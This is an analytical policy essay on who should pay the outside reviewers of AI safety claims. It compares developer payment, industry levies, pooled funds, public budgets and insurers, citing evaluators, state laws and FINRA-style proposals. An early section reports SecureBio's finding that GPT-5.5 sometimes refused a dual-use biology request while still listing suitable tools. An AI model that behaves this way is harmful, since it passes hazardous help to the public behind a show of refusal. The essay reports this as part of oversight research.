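# Who Should Pay the Reviewers of AI Safety Claims: Developer Payment, Industry Levies, Public Budgets and Pooled Funds

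## Who reviews AI safety claims and who pays them

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public statements about how dangerous those systems are. A developer may state, for example, that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and offer test results in support. A safety claim is a statement of this kind together with its evidence. Because the developer has a commercial interest in the answer, outside nonprofits, university groups, consultancies and government institutes check some of these claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Here, "reviewer" means anyone outside the company who does either.

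Reviewers need money for expert staff and computing time. It can come from the developer, a charge on the whole industry, taxes, donors or insurers. People disagree about who should pay because a reviewer who depends on a payer may hesitate to publish something the payer dislikes.

### One week with GPT-5.5

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. For the tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so SecureBio was testing how the model itself responded to them. One set of tasks followed a protein design process that has both benign and harmful uses. The model often refused, but it sometimes declined to recommend a tool for the harmful use and then listed suitable tools as general information. In one task, every run contained a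 refusal, yet the model still earned marks. SecureBio's staff found the same pattern in a second benchmark and in long conversations with the model.

SecureBio also called the model's refusals in conversation "relatively robust", and because it tested with the filters off, it could not tell how the finished product would behave. Still, a company about to launch a model would not welcome a finding that some of the model's refusals give away the answer.

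OpenAI and SecureBio both had a financial interest in that sentence. Fixing the fault could take time and reduce OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI had also covered SecureBio's costs for the assessment, so SecureBio risked losing a client. A separate division of SecureBio was also waiting for a decision on a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company; the grant eventually came to $17.2 million. SecureBio published the finding while the decision was pending. This is some evidence that a developer-funded reviewer can report bad news, but it is weak because outsiders would not be able to tell if a reviewer had toned down a paragraph to keep a client.

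SecureBio has tried to remove the problem through its contracts. *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* states that SecureBio asks companies for payment in some engagements and declines it in others, discloses which, and never accepts payment that depends on results. It keeps control of its methods and its write-up. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot redact a result because it is unfavourable. These rules are sensible, but they govern only existing engagements, not OpenAI's decision about whether to invite SecureBio back.

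### The payment arrangements

The oldest term in this debate, "issuer-pays", comes from the bond market, where a company that issues bonds hires and pays the agency that rates them. Many blame this model for the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The AI equivalent is developer-pays, in which the developer hires and pays the reviewer of its own safety claims. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) draw this parallel in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They worry about ratings shopping, in which a firm seeks several opinions and hires whoever gives the most favorable one, so reviewers learn to be lenient to win repeat business.

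A levy is a compulsory charge on the firms in an industry, set by a formula, that pays for oversight or review. A pooled fund holds money from several contributors, often voluntary ones, in a separate body that selects and pays the reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues combine the two by proposing that legislators make companies pay into a pooled fund, which would effectively be a levy. A public budget is tax money that a legislature grants to an agency. Donors are foundations and individuals who give to reviewers without buying a particular review. Insurers are included because they would have to pay for some of the harm an AI system causes, so they have their own reason to find out how likely that harm is.

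### Four powers behind "who pays"

Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers hold the data, logs and models, and so largely control which questions get asked, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns. It is more useful to ask separately who supplies the money, who chooses the reviewer, who sets the fee and scope, and who controls access and publication, though people tend to combine these questions into "who pays".

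Who funds a review matters mainly because the funder can withdraw the money. Under a levy, developers still pay for their own review, but at least on paper, no single developer can stop the payments after a bad verdict.

The party that pays a reviewer need not be the one that chooses it. In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order a firm to undergo an outside review by a "skilled person". According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. The incentives are quite different depending on who makes the appointment. Assignment means that the choice is made outside the reviewed firm, whether by a regulator, a fund or a lottery. Kalkar and colleagues favour assignment for AI, but they would let a company object to a reviewer over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications,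 without letting it pick the replacement.

Fee and scope deserve more attention than they get. A reviewer who is asked a narrow enough question can answer it honestly and still leave the public with a false impression. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three functions for outside assessors: confirming that the developer's own tests support its conclusions, testing the model with independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum says the third function is less about evaluating safety claims. A developer that pays for this help is buying a service, which creates little conflict of interest unless someone later presents the work as an independent check.

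Whoever writes the test also sets part of the scope, even if somebody else runs it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford's Martin School, lists four options for who writes tests: government, government with contractors, third parties funded by grants, or the AI company. It notes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting one can blur. Kalkar and colleagues would pay reviewers for completing agreed stages, such as delivering an evidence package that others can inspect. They would rule out extra pay for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since either would bias the reviewer.

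Control over access and publication may be the hardest of these powers to take from a developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its later flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before release, but SecureBio received four and cut back its assessment. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several reviewers have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside reviewers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

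Timing also matters because a late review, though useful, may find problems only after some customers already have the model. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the tests before release again ran with OpenAI's content filters off. SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released it to a limited group of organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol then refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models.

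These limits apply regardless of who paid. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and takes no payment from their developers, said in one of its reports that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Each of the five arrangements, in its usual form, puts the four powers in different hands:

| Arrangement | Supplies the money | Chooses the reviewer | Sets fee and scope | Controls access and publication |
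|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | The developer under review | The developer | The developer, in negotiation with the reviewer | The developer, within the limits of the contract |
| Levy or pooled fund | Firms in the industry, by formula or by agreement | The fund or a regulator | The fund or a regulator | The developer, unless law or the fund's terms compel access |
| Public budget | Taxpayers | A government agency, which may do the work itself | The agency | The developer, unless law compels access; the agency decides what to publish |
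| Donors | Foundations and individuals | Donors decide whom to support; the reviewer decides what to review | The reviewer, within the terms of the grant | The developer for anything non-public; the reviewer for the rest |
| Insurers | The insurer, which can recover the cost in premiums | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer can demand access as a condition of cover, and need not publish |

Real schemes combine features from different rows. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The developer must "retain" the auditor, so it chooses its own reviewer. Under California's SB 813, which the state passed in September 2026, a state agency will instead decide which private bodies qualify as independent verification organisations, with official standing to assess AI systems, but no developer has to use one.

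The access column changes least from row to row. When a fund or a treasury, rather than the developer, pays the reviewer, it usually chooses the reviewer too. But a change of payer does not give the reviewer access to the developer. Only a legal duty or an enforceable contract does.

### Who reviews and who pays in 2026

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides the best count so far. The researchers traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer had evaluated its own model. The other evaluations, roughly 166, average a little over two per system card. The same few outside organisations evaluate models from several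 developers, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

The researchers also found that the money behind this work comes from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and that it is more concentrated than random allocation would produce. That is a low bar, since funders don't allocate grants at random. The concentration still matters because a reviewer that falls out with one funder has few others to turn to, whether it relies on grants or is paid by a developer.

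The researchers acknowledge that the map covers only what reviewers and funders disclose. It therefore misses undisclosed payments, as well as the outside reviewers that developers sometimes use without naming, a practice Brundage and colleagues report. A reviewer paid by a developer has more reason to keep quiet about its funding than one with a foundation grant, so I suspect the developers' share is larger than it looks. Some disclosures also leave out smaller payments. Epoch AI, a research institute that builds AI benchmarks, publishes a list of its paid engagements but may omit those under $30,000. The list includes two developers: OpenAI, which paid for the development of a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind, which paid for model evaluations. It also includes METR, a fellow reviewer, and the European Union's AI Office, a regulator.

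A count of evaluations also leaves out the subjects that nobody chose to evaluate. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study by a separate team, reviewed 186 release reports by developers and 248 outside sources for assessments of bias, privacy, environmental cost and effects on labour, and also drew on interviews with developers. The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on environmental impact was declining. Developers who do little of this work themselves seem unlikely to commission much of it, so a developer-pays system would probably leave those questions to other funders.

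In a survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most reviewers get the same access to a model as any ordinary user, and only a select few get early or privileged access. Developers and reviewers usually work under one-off confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. Participation is voluntary, and only a few developers take part in any depth. Reviewers "depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes funding", which Brundage and colleagues treat as a potential conflict of interest. Some of the paper's contributors work at reviewing organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in its call for much more auditing. That stake makes them more believable on this point, since reviewers gain nothing by advertising their own dependence.

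Developers describe the same facts in a different tone. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers engage outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the developer's judgement. It adds that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, told NPR that the number is a few dozen worldwide.

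This scarcity seems to have done little for reviewers' bargaining position, probably because many of them are small. It could still help them, since a developer with few alternatives cannot shop around as easily. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that a small assessor can come to rely on regular contracts from a single company. They also list subtler ties through staff who still hold shares in a former employer or hope for a job at the company they are assessing.

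According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have taken place without access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether a company follows its own safety procedures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with access close to an employee's. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture for part of the work and is paying it directly, citing the urgency of the task. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

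## The case for letting the developer pay

Anthropic treats its direct payment to Accenture as a stopgap. Others defend developer payment as a permanent arrangement, as long as a government decides who may sell the reviews. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the fullest version, first released in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require AI companies to "purchase regulatory services from a government-licensed private regulator".

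Hadfield and Clark start from two complaints about how governments handle AI now. Legislatures can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough, so they leave the detail to private standards bodies, where industry engineers do most of the drafting. That worked for steam boilers, because everyone agreed that they shouldn't explode. The Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for them in 1836. It works less well for a question like how much bias to tolerate in a hiring system, which Hadfield and Clark think voters should settle through people they can remove from office. So they want government to set the outcome and private regulators to compete over how to reach it.

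Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has argued for a related scheme he calls private governance. Ball compares it to bank supervision, and Fathom has turned it into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticises all such proposals. Under Fathom's model, independent verification organisations (IVOs) would certify developers that meet outcomes set by the state. Fathom's Andrew Freedman says this would "insulate the facts" about safety from politics.

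Hadfield and Clark would require every covered company to hire a regulator that could fine it. Fathom's scheme is optional and gives developers that join partial protection from lawsuits. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl points out that the only meaningful penalty Fathom's reviewers can impose would cut off their own revenue. Companies with the most to hide also have the least reason to join an optional scheme, because a developer that expects a bad verdict can stay out and accept the greater legal risk.

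### How a reviewer would win and lose its licence

Hadfield and Clark often use self-driving cars as an example. The government would set the outcome, perhaps a maximum accident rate or a looser principle such as keeping the public confident in road safety. A private regulator would then apply for a licence and show that its methods achieve that outcome. The government would license several regulators in each field, which could be companies or nonprofits.

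Each car company would have to choose one of the authorised regulators, sign a contract and pay for the service. The contract and the government's authorisation would together let the regulator impose requirements and collect fines. The regulator might write ordinary rules and inspect for compliance. It might also demand the cars' driving data and analyse it with its own software to catch dangerous behaviour before a crash.

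Companies could switch regulators, and would compare them on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark say regulators would not compete on how well they achieve the public goal, because each must meet the government's standard to keep its licence. The government would check by measuring results. It could count the accidents each regulator's clients cause, sample bank transactions to see how much money laundering a regulator misses, or try to break into drones that a regulator has approved. If the results were poor, it could attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

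Hadfield and Clark accept that this threat must be believable. A government will hesitate to shut down a regulator if its clients have no other regulator to switch to. They therefore want enough business in each field to support several regulators, possibly a limit on any one regulator's market share, and clients who can switch easily.

Easy switching also helps a client that wants to escape a strict regulator, so the scheme relies heavily on the government's measurements to keep regulators from becoming lenient. Car accidents are frequent enough to count, but nobody can count the bioweapons attacks that a language model nearly made possible, and a careless reviewer could have the same spotless record as a careful one for years. The government would then have to judge the reviewers' methods instead of their results, which takes much of the expertise that the proposal assumes government lacks.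 Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would need to build their own technical skill and that regulatory markets won't suit every circumstance. Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models looks like one of the hardest cases for such markets.

The market is also small, with only a handful of companies building the most advanced models and few organisations able to evaluate them. Revoking one evaluator's licence could remove much of the available expertise, which makes revocation less likely.

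### Reasons to have the developer pay

The simplest argument is fairness. A developer decides what to build, earns money from it and creates the risk, so it should pay to have the risk checked and recover the cost from its customers. Otherwise, taxpayers who never use the product would subsidise it. This is a good argument against public budgets, but it supports an industry levy equally well.

Funding from developers also grows with the amount of review work. If the law requires reviews, developers pay for each new audit, and no agency has to ask a legislature for more staff. Brundage and colleagues, who want the number of reviewers to grow quickly, favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility. Without a legal requirement, though, funding grows only if developers want more scrutiny, and their interest has been modest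 so far.

Supporters also argue that a commercial contract gives a reviewer access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in a firm's computer security. They do so under carefully controlled terms, which a developer can enforce if something leaks. But that protection comes from the signed agreement rather than the payment. Although payment may make a developer more comfortable granting access, METR gets access without it, and SecureBio's time with GPT-6 Astra was cut short even though OpenAI has covered SecureBio's costs.

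Hadfield and Clark put more weight on competition. Methods for testing and controlling AI systems are expensive to invent, and they think these methods are "unlikely to be built in the public sector". Much of this work already happens inside AI companies, including red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. Hadfield and Clark would move part of it to independent firms, which would be accountable to governments through licensing and would compete for developers' business.

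Whether competition would produce better reviews depends on what developers want from a reviewer. If they choose on price and efficiency, reviewers will get cheaper and faster, but they will get better at finding dangers only if the government keeps raising the standard. Scholl expects reviewers to settle at the legal minimum, and notes that customers of AI companies may not object, since they don't bear all the harm from an accident. He also points out that assigning reviewers at random, a remedy that reformers discussed for credit ratings, would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. The competition argument therefore depends on the developer choosing its reviewer as well as paying it. Reviewers could still compete under assignment, for example by earning more assignments with a good record, but that would be a different market from the one Hadfield and Clark describe.

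Supporters find financial audit the most reassuring precedent. Listed companies pay their own auditors, and investors rely on the results. But in the United States, a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, has hired the auditor since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. The Act also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The precedent therefore supports developer payment combined with substantial safeguards.

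The comparison with financial auditing is also imperfect. Shareholders own the company that pays the auditor, lose money when the accounts are wrong, and can sue. The people an AI system harms may have no connection with its developer, so fewer of the people who need an accurate review have any influence over the reviewer. Supporters reply that a reviewer's concern for its reputation would keep it honest, but critics consider this too weak a safeguard.

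### The laws that adopt the model

Legislators have acted faster than evidence has accumulated. Illinois has enacted a law requiring audits, the FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives, and Connecticut and California have created official categories of reviewer. None of these measures takes the choice of reviewer away from the developer.

| Measure | Status | Must a developer have a review? | Who selects the reviewer? | Who pays? |
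|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year, if it is large | The developer, which must "retain" an auditor | The developer, since retaining an auditor normally means paying it |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | House bill, introduced in July 2026 | Yes, if it is among the largest frontier developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Typically the developer |
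| Connecticut pilot | Law since spring 2026 | Apparently not; certification helps a company in court | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | The developer, if it wants a review | The developer may pay, at market rates |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | No | Whoever commissions the audit | The client; a reasonable fee does not disqualify the auditor |

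The entries for the FRONTIER Act and Connecticut rely on the Institute for Law and AI, which opposes this way of paying reviewers and would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. Under the federal bill, an IVO would also report to federal overseers, so the developer would not be the only one to see its findings. That seems an improvement on an ordinary consulting contract. Virginia has taken the smaller step of telling a state commission to study the IVO model.

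The Institute also wrongly reports that SB 813 failed. The bill entered the statute book on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, announced the signing. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that its companion became Chapter 178 the same day.

The Institute was describing a real proposal, though, and it failed. An earlier version of SB 813 had the state attorney general approve the private reviewers. If a model they certified later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Fathom was the source of the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB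 813* (2026), and it got official reviewers but not the main incentive for developers to use them. Developers don't have to hire a reviewer, so demand may be low unless courts or customers start to care whether a model has been reviewed.

Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state's Government Operations Agency chooses the IVOs. An applicant has to show its qualifications, its planned tests and methods, and how it would manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor the amount may depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO that cover failure to follow standards, false statements, conflicts that impair independence, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the reviewer's integrity or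 competence.

Hadfield and Clark would judge a reviewer by outcomes, whereas California will judge it mostly by its conduct. Judging conduct is easier to administer, since the agency doesn't have to measure rare disasters. But a reviewer whose paperwork is in order could miss a serious danger and keep its status, unless the agency treated the miss as evidence of incompetence.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with California law must be on a state register. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Auditors must tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked access or evidence, which would make it harder to pass off a narrow review as a broad one.

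Neither California law requires anyone to publish a verdict. Under AB 1405 the auditor gives its report to the client. Under SB 813 an IVO sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, but the report doesn't have to include what the IVO found at any developer. The public might therefore never learn what a reviewer found, even if the reviewer was frank with the company that hired it.

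Governor Gavin Newsom has already asked whether the laws go far enough. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, he signed an order on 18 September that brings forward the criteria for IVOs to May 2027 and key work on the register to December 2027. The order also calls for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether large developers should have IVOs on site. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that Hadfield is one of four experts advising on it. If California required on-site reviewers, SB 813's payment rule would presumably let the developers pay them.

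### What each safeguard blocks

A ban on fees that depend on the verdict stops a developer from buying a good result outright. SB 813 includes such a ban, and SecureBio has a similar rule of its own, but neither addresses a reviewer's hope of another contract next year.

A limit on how much income may come from one client addresses that hope directly, because a reviewer can afford to lose a client that provides a tenth of its revenue. One model is the European rule that an audit firm must raise the matter with a listed company's audit committee when that company has provided more than 15% of the firm's fees for three years in a row. A strict 15% cap in AI would require every reviewer to have at least seven paying clients. A reviewer that works only on the most advanced models might not find seven, and would then need grants, government contracts or work for smaller companies to stay under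 the cap. California has set no such figure. SB 813 forbids an IVO to depend on the assessed company for its operations or management, but leaves financial ties to the reviewer's own conflict-of-interest policy and to criteria the agency has yet to write.

Bans on shareholdings and side services close off other ways a developer's money could influence a reviewer. Without them, a developer could pay the same firm a modest audit fee and a generous consulting fee. AB 1405 bars an audit if the auditor has an interest or relationship that people would reasonably expect to impair its independence. It also stops auditors from checking their own work, so a firm could not design a developer's safety controls and then certify them. The reasonable-expectation test leaves room for argument. For example, it is unclear whether SecureBio's grant from the OpenAI Foundation would fail it. A flat ban would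 settle such cases but exclude some of the few capable reviewers.

Cooling-off periods stop people from carrying loyalties from one job to the next. Brundage and colleagues want them both for auditors who move to developers and for developers' employees who become auditors. An auditor who hopes to join a developer has a reason to be agreeable, and a former employee may end up judging decisions that they helped to make. AB 1405 bars people from auditing an activity for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred an auditor from working for the audited company for a year afterwards, but the final law bars individual auditors only from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

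Rotation, which forces a company to change its auditor after some years, limits the future income that a reviewer might want to protect. The new reviewer may also notice what the last one missed. But each change gives the developer another chance to look for a lenient reviewer, so rotation works better when the developer doesn't control the replacement.

Brundage and colleagues also call for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard terms of engagement. Disclosure lets readers discount a report but does not change the reviewer's incentives. Standard terms would do more to limit ratings shopping. If every reviewer asked for the same access, time and right to publish, a developer could not pick the one that asked for least, although it could still pick the most lenient one. AEF-1 is a similar effort from the reviewers' side, but its twenty-day guideline would have more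 effect if developers could not find reviewers willing to do the work in four days. Brundage and colleagues don't think these measures are enough, and they urge work on payment models that make reviewers less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The companies choose their auditors.

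Several of the safeguards above are firm rules in the Act. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to what it is auditing in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The ten-year limit is generous by the standards of AI, since Anthropic, founded in 2021, would not yet have had to change its reviewer under the same limit.

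The platform must publish the audit report, which gives a verdict of positive, positive with comments or negative. After either of the last two verdicts, the platform has a month to respond to the recommendations and must justify any it rejects. The first reports, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms, came out in late 2024 and included negative findings on some obligations. Auditors who depend on a platform's fee will therefore sometimes criticise the platform in public, at least when the law sets the questions and requires publication.

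The reports are weaker evidence of whether the auditors looked hard enough. Critics complain that auditors relied on the platforms' own benchmarks where the Act is vague, and that they mostly checked whether procedures existed. An auditor can confirm that a company carried out a risk assessment without showing that it was any good. Vague standards would be a larger problem in AI safety, where reviewers still disagree about how to measure many of the risks. A developer that both paid the reviewer and supplied the benchmark would have a great deal of influence over the findings.

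## The case for an industry levy or pooled fund

Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms hire and pay their own auditors. They also pay a yearly fee, which funds only the European Commission's supervision of them. Proposals for AI often blur the difference between funding an overseer and paying reviewers. If a levy funds only an overseer, a developer can still hire a lenient reviewer and hope the overseer doesn't notice. If the levy pays the reviewers, and whoever holds the money also picks them, the developer loses that choice.

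Developers could set up a voluntary pooled fund quickly because, unlike a levy, it doesn't need a law, but any of them could stop contributing after an embarrassing report.

Under an industry levy or a pooled fund, the reviewer doesn't depend on a single developer for work. If six developers pay into a fund and the fund hires the reviewer, the reviewer needn't lose its next job over a harsh report on one of them. A fund could also commission work that no developer would order, such as studies of environmental impact.

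### A fund that hires the reviewers

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. The leading AI companies would each contribute a suggested 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI (data centres, chips and other lasting equipment), and donors could contribute too. The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, decide who qualifies as an assessor and approve the methods. Assessors would rotate away from a company after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

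Their historical model is the German TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it grew into a network that now tests cars and medical devices. The precedent shows that businesses will sometimes pay jointly for inspection before any law requires it. But AI developers have a weaker reason to contribute than the boiler owners had, because a brewer whose boiler blew up lost his own brewery, while much of the harm from an AI system could fall on strangers.

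The sums are modest for companies of this size. Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, and 0.05% of that is roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. They compare this with what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. Capital spending has since risen, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion or so that year. The same rate would raise about $362 million from those four companies, close to the annual budget of the PCAOB.

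That figure is too high, because the $725 billion also includes data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon's warehouses. Koivula and Tlaie mean to charge only the part related to general-purpose AI, although their estimate appears to use total spending. If a tenth of the $725 billion counted, the fund would get about $36 million a year. Top engineers cost around $1 million a year each, according to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, so the fund could pay for about 36 and would have nothing left for computing time. Somebody would also have to decide which spending counts, and every company would have a reason to report a low number.

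Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the new fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, which mixes company and philanthropic money. They also cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, because the Meridian Institute ran it. But they call this the model that the fund "initially adopted", which implies that Meridian was no longer in charge by July 2025. The precedent is also weak because the AI Safety Fund gives grants for safety research, so its record can't show whether reviewers would feel free to criticise the companies that fund them.

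*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommended central funding. It compared 13 kinds of audit, mostly American, in fields from children's toys to nursing homes. In nine, the audited party chose and paid a private auditor. In the other four, a public body did the auditing. None paid private auditors from a pooled fund, so a legislature that wanted such a scheme for AI would have few working examples to copy.

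Raji and colleagues nonetheless think the evidence favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They rely partly on a randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them. They also want an oversight board, modelled on the PCAOB, to set the scope and standards of audits, discipline auditors and decide whether to require rotation. A government could create the board without the fund, and much of what the industry proposed in 2026 would lead to roughly that arrangement.

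### The proposals modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join it and fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Thomas, who proposed an organisation of this type for AI in April 2026, notes that Congress has also used the model for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

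Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, that industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. FARO would set standards, but developers would hire their own auditors to check each year whether they had followed their published safety frameworks. Developers could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to FARO but not to the public. Under this plan, developers would still pay their own reviewers, while the industry as a whole would fund the overseer.

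In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It calls for a Standards Body whose money would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing power. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would begin by designing tests with the developers and later build its own secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Outside auditors would help.

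Hassabis's design comes closer than Google's to industry funding of independent review, because the body itself would do much of the testing. He says little about how the body would set each company's contribution, and during the voluntary stage a company could presumably refuse both to pay and to be reviewed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third plan, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. It was unclear how the government would fund the body or what kinds of assessment it would require, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and carried by Claims Journal.

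Thomas gives more financial detail than any of these. In his design, a levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the organisation, whose own staff would examine developers.

| Scheme | Who pays in | What the money pays for | Who picks a developer's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund | Leading developers by agreement, plus donors | Outside assessors | The fund |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Mostly industry | Tests, staff and computing power | The body, which does much of the testing itself |
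| Google's FARO | Industry | Standards and oversight of audits | The developer |
| Thomas's organisation | Sellers of computing power, by law | Rule-writing, tests and examinations | The organisation, using its own staff |
| Digital Services Act fee | Very large platforms and search engines, by law | The European Commission's supervision | The platform |

### Where the American plans stand

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed watchdog to be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). At first the politics looked favourable. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised it, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). In mid-August officials presented a FINRA-style plan to President Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

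Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* relays Politico's reporting that the Meta chief told Trump that month that he opposed the watchdog. The White House was also considering a rival model from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, on a Chinese financial news site, describes Sacks's model as a voluntary industry body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films.

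By October the administration had moved towards voluntary measures. Bessent, whose department had worked on the regulator, was now urging the industry to police itself, according to the Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Trump had backed a voluntary framework of outside audits and stronger internal controls. A task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role, which would make its report due in about February 2027.

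Nobody had created the body by 2 December 2026, when *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) listed it among the ideas that policymakers and pundits had floated. The paper also describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. This fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, though the company has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

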